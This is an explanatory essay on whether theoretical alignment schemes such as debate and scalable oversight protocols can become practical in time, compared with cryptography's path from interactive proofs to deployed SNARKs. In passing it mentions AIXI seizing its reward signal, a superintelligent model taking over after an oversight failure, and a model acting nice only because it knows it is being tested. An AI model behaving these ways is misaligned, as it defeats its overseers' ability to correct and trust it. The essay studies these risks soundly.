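# Whether impractical theoretical results in AI alignment can become usable tools in time, judged by the record of cryptography

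## Feasibility proofs, running costs and deployment

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Most of it is experimental. Researchers train a model, look at what it does and change the training. A smaller part is theoretical and consists of schemes for training or supervising AI systems, with mathematical proofs that the schemes work under stated conditions. Developers cannot yet run most of these schemes as the proofs describe them, either because doing so would cost too much or because nobody knows whether the conditions hold.

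Cryptography has a long record of theoretical results that were impractical when first proved. In the 1980s its theorists proved that several tasks were possible, such as convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why, or computing on data that several parties keep secret from one another. For years the methods required too much computation for almost anyone to use. Some now run on billions of devices, while others have never been used in practice. This record bears directly on alignment because some alignment proofs extend the same mathematics, and some of the same researchers are writing them.

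### What a feasibility result leaves out

A feasibility result is a proof that some method performs a task with resources that grow acceptably as the task gets larger, however large those resources are in practice. "Acceptably" nearly always means in polynomial time, where the number of steps for an input of size n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n. Running times of n² or n³ steps are polynomial, but 2ⁿ steps, which doubles each time n grows by one, is not.

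Theorists have decent reasons for drawing the line at polynomial time. The constant depends on the machine and the programmer's skill, and a polynomial-time method stays polynomial when it calls another one as a subroutine. Exponential growth makes a method unusable on large inputs. At n = 1,000, 2ⁿ has 302 digits, which is more steps than any computer will ever take. An *asymptotic* account of cost describes only growth and ignores constant factors. The *concrete cost* is the seconds, bytes, money or human judgments that a run of a realistic size takes.

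A method that runs in polynomial time can still be too slow to use. Consider two polynomial-time methods on a machine that does 10⁹ steps a second, with an input of size 1,000. One that needs n² steps finishes in a thousandth of a second, while one that needs 10⁹·n³ steps takes almost 32 years. For small inputs, the second method is even slower than an exponential one. At n = 40, 2ⁿ steps take about 18 minutes and 10⁹·n³ steps take about 18 hours.

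Now suppose somebody cuts the constant from 10⁹ to 10³. The running time falls from 32 years to 17 minutes, and a useless method becomes usable, though the asymptotic statement ("this runs in time proportional to n³") has not changed. Much of the work of turning a proof into a product consists of improvements like this, which don't appear in a feasibility theorem.

We also cannot tell from the theorem which methods will get such an improvement. In 2002 three Indian computer scientists found a primality test that runs in polynomial time, is always correct and relies on no unproved assumption. Programmers still use older tests, which are much faster and have a negligible chance of error. Engineers largely ignored Robert Gallager's error-correcting codes of 1960 because decoding them took too much computation for the hardware of the day, but others rediscovered the codes in 1996 and they are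 now in common use.

### Checking a claim by random questions

The proofs most directly relevant to alignment are about checking an AI model's work. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns to write long legal contracts. To train it, the developer has to know whether each contract is good, but paying a person to read the whole document is too expensive for a single training signal.

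Suppose the contract has 10,000 passages and the model claims that a competent lawyer would approve every one. The model is the *prover*, the powerful but untrusted party that makes a claim. The developer, who can do only a little checking, is the *verifier*. The lawyer's judgment serves as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. The verifier picks passages at random and asks the lawyer to judge them.

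If 1% of the passages are bad, a verifier who asks about one random passage will miss the problem 99% of the time. With 300 questions the verifier misses it about 5% of the time, and with a thousand, less than once in 20,000. The verifier therefore accepts a false claim only with small probability, a property called *soundness*. The companion property, *completeness*, is that an honest prover with a true claim convinces the verifier. The number of questions needed depends on the share of bad passages, not the length of the contract, so 300 would work just as well for a million passages.

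But suppose that only one passage is bad, a clause that signs away the company. With three hundred questions, the verifier misses it 97% of the time and accepts the false claim. To catch it reliably, the verifier would have to read nearly everything.

Cryptographers get round this by designing proofs so that a prover who makes a false claim cannot correctly answer a large share of the verifier's possible questions. *Verification in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Goldwasser, Kolli and Anand, 2026), illustrates the idea with a Rubik's cube. The prover claims that some short sequence of moves solves a scrambled cube, and shows the verifier a position from the middle of that sequence. The verifier tosses a coin and asks to see either the moves that lead to that position or the moves that lead from it to the solved cube. If no such solution exists, the prover must lack at least one of the two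 halves, so the verifier catches the false claim at least half the time. After twenty rounds, the chance that the prover has escaped detection is at most (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million.

Classical theorems do something similar for a vast range of computations. They rewrite the computation as equations in which one false claim forces others, until a random check exposes one. This requires a full specification of the computation, and nobody can fully specify a lawyer's judgment. A result *relativizes* if it stays true when all parties can consult an arbitrary oracle, and the classical theorems about a single prover do not. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can relativize for every computation. When the outcome hinges on every oracle answer, as when one bad clause can ruin a contract, the verifier has to check them all.

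One solution is to add a second prover who looks for the flaw. This is the idea behind debate, an oversight scheme in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Chen and colleagues instead restrict themselves mainly to *robust* computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. They consider this natural when the oracle represents people, since people make mistakes anyway, and they suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

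Having five lawyers review each passage would protect against a careless lawyer. But a contract with 10,000 passages would then produce 50,000 answers, and changing three of them could still change the verdict from bad to good. The condition therefore excludes some of the tasks for which a developer would most want a guarantee.

Even when an asymptotic result holds, the savings in practice can be much smaller than it suggests. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) tests a protocol for robust computations in which the verifier can reset the prover to an earlier state. The largest computation tested made 2²⁶ (about 67 million) oracle calls. The verifier needed a median of about 76 questions to check it, with a roughly one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false claim. The gain in running time was far smaller. The verifier was faster than doing the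 whole computation itself only once the computation had about seven million oracle calls, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time. These times exclude a preparation step, which the verifier performs once for each computation and then reuses.

The oracle in that test was a small program that classifies images of digits, so its answers took almost no time. Had it been a person who needs a minute per question, checking would have taken 76 minutes, against some 128 years for running the computation directly, and would have saved time on much smaller computations. Which figures matter depends on whether computing time or human time is scarce. The honest prover also has to work through the entire computation, including the oracle's answers, so if people were the oracle, a model would have to predict their answers accurately.

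### Alignment schemes and the case for proving things about them

An alignment scheme is a procedure for training or supervising an AI system, together with an argument that the resulting system will behave as intended. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a possible scheme, which combines a training method, debate, with four claims that a developer would have to defend to show that the system is safe. The underlying protocol also requires that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough, and that the computation be stable, meaning that small variations in the probabilities that go into it do not greatly change the answer. If stability fails for some question, the protocol returns no answer. This is not in itself dangerous, but a scheme that cannot answer a large share of the relevant questions is not much use.

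Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate and a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, explained in a June 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours why theory is useful even though AI companies learn so much from experiments. He argues that all the companies' evidence comes from models that are not superintelligent, meaning not yet far beyond people at most intellectual work. Their behaviour could shift once they do work that people can no longer judge. He recalls that a DeepMind model called Sparrow had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions, but readily produced racist poems once the team also trained it to write poetry. A mathematical model of a superintelligent system lets researchers examine a training method beyond the range of their data. By that standard, Irving says, none of the methods now in use definitely works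 at scale.

The opposing argument is that experiments have served machine learning very well for decades, and Irving grants that the companies may turn out to be right to rely on them. His own field offers some evidence for this. Experiments with human debaters revealed one of the best-known weaknesses of debate, that a dishonest debater can win with an argument too tangled for anyone to find the flaw, and the theoretical account came later. A proof covers only the failures that its model includes, so the need for proofs is not a reason to run fewer experiments.

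### Five stages, and a test for a usable tool

A theoretical method that ends up in people's hands typically passes through five stages.

| Stage | What marks it | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Someone describes the task and a possible approach | Whether any method can work |
| Feasibility proof | A theorem establishes that a method works at an acceptably growing cost | The concrete cost, and whether the conditions hold in practice |
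| First implementation | Researchers run the method and measure it | How it copes with real inputs and real adversaries |
| First production use | People other than the researchers use it routinely, with something at stake | Whether anyone else finds it worth the price |
| Wide use | Many organisations rely on it | How long the guarantee will last |

The *delay* is the number of years from the first feasibility proof to the first production use. Stages can coincide, as when Guan and colleagues published their proof and their first implementation in the same paper. A method can also be used before it is proved feasible. One of the standard methods for proving that large numbers are prime has been in use for decades, though nobody has proved that it always runs in polynomial time. Similarly, according to Irving, the leading AI companies all use some form of scalable oversight without proofs.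 Scalable oversight is the family of methods by which a weaker overseer supervises AI systems on tasks it cannot check directly. A proved scheme therefore competes with cheaper, unproved methods that developers already know how to run.

Production use alone is too weak a standard for alignment. A scheme counts as a usable alignment tool if it runs in the training or deployment of a leading AI model at a cost the developer accepts, and if someone has checked whether the assumptions of its proof hold in that setting.

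The alignment tax is the extra cost of building or running an AI system safely instead of in the cheapest way. How much of it developers will accept depends partly on their circumstances. Irving thinks that methods two to ten times slower than the alternative might be usable during a temporary pause in AI development, but that developers in an outright race would find them hard to adopt. Developers could therefore reject a scheme one year and adopt it the next, with no change in the mathematics.

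Examining the conditions means measuring how often they fail on the questions the model actually faces, and finding out what happens when they do. It does not require showing that they always hold. A company that trained its best model by debate at an acceptable cost would still lack the guarantee if it did not know whether stability held for a tenth of its questions or for nearly all of them.

The question is how likely a scheme at a given stage is to become a usable tool before it is needed. The need becomes acute when AI systems do important work that people cannot check, and nobody knows when that will happen. As of June 2026, Irving's single most likely case was superintelligence within two to three years, though he allowed that it could take ten. A scheme that today consists of a theorem and a toy experiment would therefore have until about 2029 to be used in training a leading model,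 or until about 2036 on the longer estimate.

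## Three answers to the question

People who work on alignment disagree about whether its theory will become usable in time. Some expect practical versions to follow the proofs, as happened in parts of cryptography. Others expect practical versions to arrive too late. Still others think the comparison with cryptography is misleading, because alignment mainly lacks a precise statement of its goal, and making a method more efficient does not provide one.

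### Practical versions follow proofs

One argument for working on impractical methods is that if nobody knows how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, nobody knows how to solve it on a real computer either. Theorists who argue this way call a method that ignores the limits of real computers an *unbounded* solution, and their main example is chess.

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about a touring automaton that appeared to play chess. He concluded, correctly, that a person was hiding inside, but he also argued that no machine could ever play the game. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, while the course of a chess game depends on an opponent who is free to choose. Poe had noticed that chess is hard to compute because a game can branch in so many ways. He thought the problem was impossible because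 he had no idea how a machine might handle the branching.

In principle, a machine can play chess perfectly by searching every line of play. Claude Shannon described the method in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). The machine lists every legal move, every reply to it, and so on until each line ends in a win, a draw or a loss, which the rules ensure will eventually happen. It then works backwards from these endings to the opening. A position is won for White if it is White's turn and at least one move leads to a position won for White, or if it is Black's turn and every move does.

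Shannon then worked out what it would cost. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10¹²⁰. A machine that examined a million lines of play a second would need "over 10⁹⁰ years" to choose its first move. (That is generous to the machine. The division comes to about 10¹⁰⁶.)

So Shannon settled for a program that plays imperfectly. It looks only a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small adjustments for things like weak pawns. The program then picks the move with the best score after the opponent's strongest replies.

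IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper. It still looked ahead, scored positions and worked backwards, but custom chips let it examine about 200 million positions a second. It also used techniques that were not in Shannon's paper, such as alpha-beta pruning, which abandons a line of play once it is clear that one player would never allow it. At best, this cuts 10¹²⁰ lines to about 10⁶⁰, which would still have taken Deep Blue around 10⁴⁴ years. Deep Blue therefore ran an approximation of the unbounded method, with no guarantee, and its makers learned how good it was by having it play strong opponents.

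The chess example partly supports the theorists, because the machine that won kept the outline of the unbounded method. It did not keep the guarantee of perfect play, though, and in alignment a guarantee is the reason to want a proof. However, exhaustive search takes exponential time, so Shannon's method was never a feasibility result. Oversight protocols that provably run in polynomial time start from a better position than computer chess did in 1950.

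Theorists who favour unbounded solutions think researchers are still as confused about much of alignment as Poe was about mechanical chess. They say nobody can write a program that would be a well-behaved superintelligence even on an impossibly large computer. They want to clear up that confusion in the simplest possible setting before worrying about how much computation a solution needs. A precise specification also makes faults harder to explain away. Around 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an idealised agent that uses unlimited computation to collect as much reward as possible. Critics pointed out that such an agent would try to seize control of its own reward signal. Because Hutter had defined the agent with a formula, nobody could reply that the critics had misunderstood it.

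Theorists can also mislead themselves by assuming unlimited computing power. Suppose they want to know how an AI system could build a successor that keeps its goals. Under this assumption, the system could simulate the successor and see what it does. But a system must be larger than its successor to simulate it exactly, so this works only if each generation is weaker than the last. This approach avoids the hard part of the problem, which is approving a successor whose exact actions the builder cannot predict.

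The opening observation is true, because any method that works on a real computer would also work on an unlimited one. If we have no solution for an unlimited computer, we have no solution yet. But this doesn't mean theorists will find one first. Engineers trained neural networks to recognise cats without anyone having written down an exact procedure for doing it.

Geoffrey Irving argues for theory on the grounds that a mathematical model can stand in for systems nobody has built yet. His argument doesn't require theorists to be the first to study those systems. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving, who has since co-founded Resolution, a research organisation betting heavily on theory, describes two other ways to study them in advance. Researchers can train the most capable model possible, which is mainly what the AI companies do, or design a small experiment that reproduces one obstacle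 they expect later.

Irving thinks the companies' approach is riskier for alignment than for capabilities because developers may be unable to recover from an alignment mistake. While DeepMind was developing AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, the program sometimes trained against itself until it appeared superhuman and then lost badly to a human player. The team noticed, changed something and tried again. Suppose oversight fails in 20% of new models, for capabilities and alignment alike. A developer whose oversight fails for capabilities gets a weak model and loses a generation, but if it fails for alignment in a superintelligent model, the model might take over and the developer doesn't get another try. The chance of avoiding an alignment failure for five generations is 0.8⁵, or about a third.

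Irving also thinks theory could arrive in time, partly because so little has been tried. Alignment research is at most 25 years old, and for most of that time only a few people worked on it, using a few approaches. He thinks some of the gaps could close in six months or a year if the field mainly lacks good definitions and the mathematics behind them is shallow. He agrees that the outlook is poor if the field needs decades of deep theory. He takes some hope from physics, where engineers can predict how a steel beam will bend without a theory of its atoms. A theory of AI systems might similarly not need the details of their design. He also expects AI to speed up theory more than experiments, since software can check a proof.

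His idea of success is also more modest than a fully proved system. AI companies already use scalable oversight, which has many possible versions. A theorist might show, in a simplified setting, that one version overcomes a particular obstacle and another does not, and a company could then concentrate on the first. This could happen much faster than turning a new protocol into a product, because the company would be choosing among methods it can more or less run already. But it would gain only a reason to prefer one method, not assurance that the method works. Irving describes everything his organisation is trying as "a bank shot".

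### They follow too late

The pessimistic argument about timing also starts with a success, public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. The idea sounds impossible at first, but it now protects most of the internet's traffic. People who make this argument accept that some strange-looking alignment ideas may eventually work too, but they worry about how long cryptographers took to find out what they were trying to build.

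Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, and a year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA, the best-known such system. The original version of RSA encrypts a message, written as a number m, as mᵉ mod N, where e and N are public. This can be insecure even if an attacker has no general way to recover m. If she suspects that the message is either "yes" or "no", she can encrypt both with the public key and see which one matches. She can also multiply the encrypted message by 2ᵉ, which turns mᵉ into (2m)ᵉ, the encryption of twice the original number. In a sealed auction, she could double a rival's bid without learning what it was.

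Cryptographers needed years to find a definition that excludes such tricks. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed that an encrypted message should not help an attacker compute anything about the original. In 1991 Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon formulated a stricter version, in which the attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and may then ask for the decryption of any other ciphertext. The system is secure if her chance of identifying which message was encrypted exceeds 1/2 by at most a negligible amount. In 1998, twenty-two years after the original idea, Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup published the first practical system proven to meet this definition under standard assumptions.

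Companies didn't wait. In the same year, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to attack the form of RSA that web browsers were using for secure connections. An attacker could send a server about a million altered versions of an encrypted message, note which ones it rejected as badly formatted, and work out the original from the pattern. The simple way in which people first used RSA failed, but its central operation has held up when the keys are long enough. Pessimists sometimes overstate the record by saying that all of the earliest public-key algorithms in use turned out to be broken.

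Pessimists expect alignment to take even longer than cryptography did. "Aligned" looks harder to define than "secure", which was already hard. Cryptographers can test an attack on an ordinary computer, but nobody can test a training method on a superintelligence that doesn't exist. If very capable AI arrives within a few years, the best schemes available by then might resemble early RSA, close to the right idea but with flaws that nobody has defined well enough to look for.

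Such schemes could even do harm. Developers who believe they have a solution may push ahead faster, and governments and donors may put less into other ways of reducing the risk. If a scheme removes a third of the danger, but confidence in it leads developers to take 50% more risk, no one is safer (1.5 × 2/3 = 1). The history of cryptography can't settle whether people would react that strongly.

One reply is that the theorists usually foresaw the failures. Rackoff and Simon published their definition several years before Bleichenbacher's attack, and the form of RSA that browsers used didn't meet it. On this account, the main problem was that companies didn't care enough about security to follow the theory, and an AI company that did care could do better. That's a fair point about the 1990s, but the outcome would then depend on companies adopting a slower, safer method when a faster one appears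 to work.

Another answer is that cryptographers defend against attackers who already exist, while alignment researchers are trying not to create one. If training never produces a system that searches for flaws in an alignment scheme, the scheme may not have to withstand every possible attack. That would make the task easier, but a developer would still need a way to tell that training had not produced such a system.

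### Cost is not the main obstacle

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist known mainly for work on quantum computing, joined OpenAI in 2022 for two years to work on alignment. The alignment team there hoped that classical theorems about checking a powerful prover would help people get the truth out of a powerful AI. One of these theorems, IP = PSPACE, shows that a weak verifier can check a prover's answer to any problem that a computer can solve using a polynomial amount of memory. But in *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, Aaronson points out that such theorems apply only to claims that someone has already stated mathematically. Nobody knows how to state mathematically that an AI will be nice and do what its user wants, and Aaronson suspects that doing so is "like, 90% of the problem".

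If this is right, the cryptographic record is a poor guide. It contains many cases in which researchers knew what they wanted to compute and found a more efficient way to compute it. Reducing the computation a proof requires by a factor of a million doesn't help a developer who can't say what the proof should show.

Aaronson's best-known work in AI safety illustrates how quickly theory can advance when the goal is clear. He wanted to mark a language model's text so that someone with a secret key could later recognise it. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving each candidate i a probability pᵢ and then choosing at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme instead uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a random-looking number rᵢ between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and picks the candidate with the largest rᵢ raised to the power 1/pᵢ.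 To anyone without the key, each candidate still appears to come up with probability pᵢ, so the text gets no worse. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers and see that the chosen tokens have unusually high values.

The scheme takes almost no computation to run. OpenAI never deployed it, partly because it feared that customers would leave for a competitor, but Google DeepMind has deployed something very similar in its Gemini models. A user can remove the watermark by having the model write in French and then translating the result with another program. To prevent this, researchers would have to mark the ideas instead of the words, and Aaronson says he doesn't know how to formalise that. So commercial concerns and the lack of a formal definition held watermarking back, while the computation required hardly mattered. However, this is a single case, and watermarking is a much easier problem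 than alignment.

Aaronson works on theory anyway, partly because he shares Irving's worry about relying on experiments alone. He describes alignment as a problem of generalisation. Any AI that a reputable company releases will have said in testing that it wants to be helpful and harmless. The question is whether it will keep acting that way in situations unlike the tests, or whether it gave those answers because it knew people were testing it. In the 1980s theorists explained when a system that does well on its training examples will also do well on new examples of the same kind. Aaronson would like comparable theorems for examples of a different kind, which would be useful even if nobody ever defined "nice".

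Proofs that treat human judgment as an oracle, like the lawyer's in the contract example, don't need a definition. But they guarantee only that the AI's answer agrees with the lawyer's, so the guarantee is no better than the lawyer's judgment.

Others are trying to define something narrower than niceness. The post *from barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* summarises two papers for the 2026 meeting of AAAI, a large AI conference. One proves that aligning an AI system to all human values is intractable, even in favourable conditions. The other formally defines corrigibility, roughly the property of accepting correction from people, and sets limits on how often it can fail when the system learns or plans imperfectly. So researchers can define parts of alignment precisely, but it took them about ten years to get from posing the problem of corrigibility in 2015 to a guarantee.

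### Does engineering usually come first?

All of this assumes that theory has a leading role, which some people doubt. In a comment on Cinera's forum post *a brief case for theorems*, Quinn noted that central banks are centuries older than macroeconomics and gambling is millennia older than probability theory. Codebreakers also read Enigma, the German cipher of the Second World War, before there was a formal theory of information. Quinn didn't find the pattern conclusive, because there are exceptions. For instance, the mathematical theory of computation preceded modern computer chips by decades.

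Quinn put more weight on a case of direct competition. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger that can also run programs. Its developers moved fast and suffered hacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A group that split off from it built Cardano, a rival designed around formal proofs. Cardano hasn't overtaken Ethereum, as it should have if proofs gave a decisive advantage. Quinn allowed that Ethereum's head start might explain this. The comparison also measures popularity rather than safety. It suggests that customers don't reward a safer design enough to make up for its other disadvantages, which is a worrying precedent for AI companies in a race.

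Others in the discussion replied that secure computer systems and cryptography do rely on proofs. One of them added that proofs about deep learning, the technique behind current AI, have mostly failed because the systems are too complex. In cryptography, practice has sometimes come before theory and sometimes after it. People wrote in cipher for thousands of years before anyone had a theory of it, but nobody computed on encrypted data until theorists asked whether it was possible.

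Even where theory could lead to a usable tool, a rougher method may be the better choice. Suppose someone has to say whether 21 hidden tosses of a fair coin came up mostly heads. One machine is easy to build but misreports each toss 1% of the time. Another is perfect but has only an even chance of being ready by the deadline. Using the imperfect machine gives the right answer about 97% of the time. Waiting for the perfect one gives the right answer 75% of the time, because the person has to guess if it isn't ready.

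This calculation depends on knowing the 1% error rate, which an engineer could measure by trying the machine on tosses she can see. Nobody can measure an error rate that way for an AI system whose work humans can't check. Some critics of theory conclude that developers should focus on making trial and error possible, for instance by increasing capabilities in small steps. The rough method is the better choice if they manage that, but they'll need some other basis for confidence if capabilities jump.

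A proof can cover failures that nobody has thought of. An engineer who proves that a bridge stays stable under every pattern of forces up to a certain strength has ruled out collapse from resonance, even if she has never heard of resonance. But a proof applies only while its assumptions hold. A proof about AI training might treat training as a continuous process, when it actually moves in small jumps. At a point where training could go either way, one jump might send the model in a direction that the proof excluded.

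### Where the answers part

Part of the disagreement is about how long the delays in cryptography were, which depends on where one starts and stops counting. An optimist can cite the roughly one year that public-key cryptography took to get from the idea to RSA, and a pessimist can cite the 22 years it took to get to a practical system with a strong proof. Which figure is right for alignment depends on whether an early, flawed alignment tool would be worth having.

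The number of results that never became practical matters as much as how long the others took. Chess and public-key cryptography are famous because they succeeded, so they can't show how often promising theorems never become useful. If most never do, even a short average delay among the successes gives little reason to expect that a new result will become practical in time.

If alignment mainly lacks efficiency, the history of cryptography is directly relevant, and better algorithms and hardware should help. If it mainly lacks a definition, the relevant part of that history is the slower work of defining "secure". Both could be true of different schemes, since an oversight protocol may need to become more efficient while a guarantee about an AI system's goals still needs to be defined.

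Finally, the historical delays all occurred when people did the work. AI systems that prove theorems and write software could greatly shorten some stages, which is partly why Irving is hopeful. It's less clear that they could shorten the search for the right definition, because no proof checker can confirm that a definition captures what people wanted.

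## How proofs of correct computation became practical

Debate and similar oversight protocols borrow much of their mathematics from older research on how a weak computer can check the work of a powerful one without redoing it. By 1992 theorists had a method that worked for almost any program, but hardly anyone outside research used it until 2016. A simple special case, proving that you hold a secret key, reached the public in about five years.

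### Proofs as conversations

In the early 1980s, two graduate students at Berkeley, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, wondered how to stop people cheating at online poker. Players would have to prove that their cards came from a random deal without showing them. Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff published a general method for such proofs in 1985 (the story is retold in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Combine Two ‘Beautiful’ Proof Methods*). In an *interactive proof*, the verifier asks random questions and the prover answers them, whereas an ordinary proof is a written document. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

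Suppose the prover claims that she can colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbours match. She colours it, covers every region with tape and lets the verifier choose a border. She then uncovers the regions on either side, which should have different colours. Before the next round she shuffles the colours, for instance by swapping red and blue. Each time, the verifier sees only a random pair of different colours, which he could have made up himself. Goldwasser and colleagues define a proof as zero knowledge if a program that has never interacted with the prover can produce fake records of the conversation that nobody can tell from real ones.

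If no valid colouring exists, at least one border must fail the test. With 100 borders, each round has at least a 1% chance of detecting the false claim, as with the contract with 1% bad passages, so 1,000 rounds almost always detect it.

Map colouring matters because computer scientists can translate many other claims into it. If a computer can check a proposed solution to a problem in polynomial time, they can turn the claim that the problem has a solution into an equivalent claim that a particular network can be coloured with three colours. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson used this translation to construct zero-knowledge proofs for all such claims, with a cryptographic lock in place of the tape. They had to assume that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

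The translation turns even a modest program into an enormous network. If the network has a million borders, the verifier needs about 14 million rounds to reduce a cheating prover's chance of escaping detection to one in a million, and the prover has to cover the whole network again in every round.

### Identification and signatures

Some claims can be proved directly, without translation. Suppose Alice publishes a large number N, whose prime factors nobody else knows, and a number y, the remainder when x² is divided by N. She keeps x secret. To prove that she knows x, she picks a random number r and sends Bob s, the remainder when r² is divided by N. Bob tosses a coin. Alice must send r if it lands heads, or the remainder of r·x if it lands tails. Bob squares her answer and checks that it has the same remainder as s for heads, or as s·y for tails.

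With N = 77 and x = 10, y is 23. If Alice picks r = 6, then s is 36. On heads she sends 6, and 6² = 36. On tails she sends 60, and both 60² and 36 × 23 leave a remainder of 58 when divided by 77. An impostor can prepare for either result but not both, because anyone who had both answers could divide them to get x (60/6 = 10). Bob learns nothing about x, since r·x looks as random as r. In practice N has hundreds of digits, and finding x from y is as hard as factoring N.

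In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir built an identification scheme that Goldwasser and colleagues describe as the first practical realisation of this idea. It needed only 1 to 4% of the multiplications that RSA did, so a smart card could run it. Around 1990, British satellite television decoders began using the scheme to check whether a viewer's card was genuine.

Fiat and Shamir also removed the need for the conversation. Alice can compute the coin tosses herself by putting her values of s and a message through a hash function, a public function whose output looks random. She can't choose convenient tosses, because changing any value of s changes all the tosses. The resulting proof is a digital signature on the message. Claus Schnorr published a more efficient scheme of this kind in 1989, and its descendants now authenticate remote logins and software on many machines.

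This line of research progressed quickly because the claim to be proved was already arithmetic. Each round takes a few multiplications, and nobody has to encode a program as arithmetic first. Proving that a company's payroll software ran correctly, by contrast, requires a proof that covers millions of separate steps.

### Short proofs of long computations

The general answer came from *probabilistically checkable proofs*, or PCPs, which Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra defined in 1992. A PCP is much longer than an ordinary proof, but the verifier needs to read only a few random places in it. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Tom Gur compared an error in an ordinary proof to a dollop of jam on a slice of toast, which is easy to miss by nibbling. A PCP spreads the jam over the whole slice. In *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, a 2015 survey, Walfish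 and Blumberg note that with later refinements, reading three randomly chosen bits of the proof is enough for one check, and the verifier can repeat the check until the risk of error is small.

The verifier still had to obtain the proof, which could be extremely long. He could ask the prover for only the entries he wanted to read, but a dishonest prover could then invent each answer to suit the question. Joe Kilian solved this in 1992. The prover hashes the entries of the proof in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one short hash remains. She sends it to the verifier before he asks anything, which commits her to every entry. When he asks for an entry, she sends it along with the hashes he needs to recompute the final one. For a proof with a billion entries, that takes about 30 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte.

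Micali then removed the conversation, much as Fiat and Shamir had, by letting a hash function choose the places to check. This gave a short proof, the ancestor of today's SNARKs, that anyone could check without contacting the prover. Soundness now held only against provers who lack the computing power to break the hash function, so cryptographers call these systems *arguments* instead of proofs. Micali also had to model the hash function as a random oracle, although no real function is perfectly random.

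Kilian's and Micali's arguments met the requirements for a feasibility result. The prover's work was polynomial in the length of the computation, and the verifier did little more work than it takes to read the input.

### How one random number exposes a lie

The PCPs of 1992 and the systems in use today share the basic trick of turning a computation into an equation between polynomials. *Pinocchio* (Parno, Howell and colleagues, 2013) illustrates it with a program that multiplies two numbers, then multiplies the result by the sum of two others. Suppose the first two numbers are 3 and 4, and the others are 2 and 5.

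| Step | Left input | Right input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 12 | 84 |

For each column, draw the straight line that has the first value at t = 1 and the second at t = 2:

- L(t) = 4t − 1 for the left inputs
- R(t) = 8t − 4 for the right inputs
- O(t) = 72t − 60 for the results

Both multiplications are correct if L(t)·R(t) − O(t) is zero at t = 1 and at t = 2. A polynomial is zero at both points exactly when it is a multiple of (t − 1)(t − 2). Here

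L(t)·R(t) − O(t) = 32t² − 96t + 64 = 32(t − 1)(t − 2).

To prove that the program ran correctly, the prover now has to show that this equation holds for every t. Her proof includes the quotient, 32.

Now suppose she claims the answer is 85. The line for the results becomes 73t − 61, and the left side of the equation becomes 32t² − 97t + 65, which is not a multiple of (t − 1)(t − 2). Whatever quotient she offers, the two sides are different polynomials of degree two, so they can agree for at most two values of t.

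So the verifier picks t at random, say t = 10. The left and right inputs give 39 × 76 = 2,964. With the honest results, O(10) is 660, and subtracting it leaves 2,304, which equals 32 × 9 × 8, so the check passes. With the false answer, O(10) is 669, and subtracting it leaves 2,295, so the check fails. If the verifier picks t from a million possible values, a false answer passes with a probability of at most two in a million.

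The false answer was off by one in a single step, but that changed the line for the results everywhere except at t = 1. A verifier who sampled individual steps of a long program could easily miss one error. With the polynomial method, if a program of a million steps contains an error, the two sides of the equation can still agree at no more than about two million values of t. Practical systems often pick t from around 10⁷⁶ values (they do the arithmetic modulo a large prime), so the chance of picking one where the two sides agree despite the error is less than one in 10⁶⁹.

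A complete protocol must also ensure that the 12 that comes out of step 1 is the same 12 that goes into step 2. Parno and colleagues do this by fixing in advance where each value appears in each column. The protocol must also spare the verifier from constructing the lines, which for a long program would take as much work as running it. The prover therefore has to evaluate the lines for him, without being able to tailor her answers to his choice of t. The projects that made these proofs practical differ mainly in how they achieve this.

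### What the first versions would have cost

For two decades, theorists used PCPs mainly to prove that certain problems are hard to solve even approximately. Few people considered running them. In 2011, Setty, Blumberg and Walfish proposed doing so in *Toward practical and unconditional verification of remote computations*. They wrote that they "no longer worry about being laughed out of the room", but admitted that their earlier designs had required too much computation by more than 11 orders of magnitude.

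Their test case was multiplying two square matrices, or tables of numbers. A year later the group built a system called Pepper, described in *Making Argument Systems for Outsourced Computation Practical (Sometimes)* (Setty, McPherson and colleagues, 2012). In the accompanying talk, Setty and colleagues estimated that checking the product of two 400 × 400 matrices with a naive PCP would take 500 trillion years of processor time, while an ordinary computer can do the multiplication itself in about a tenth of a second.

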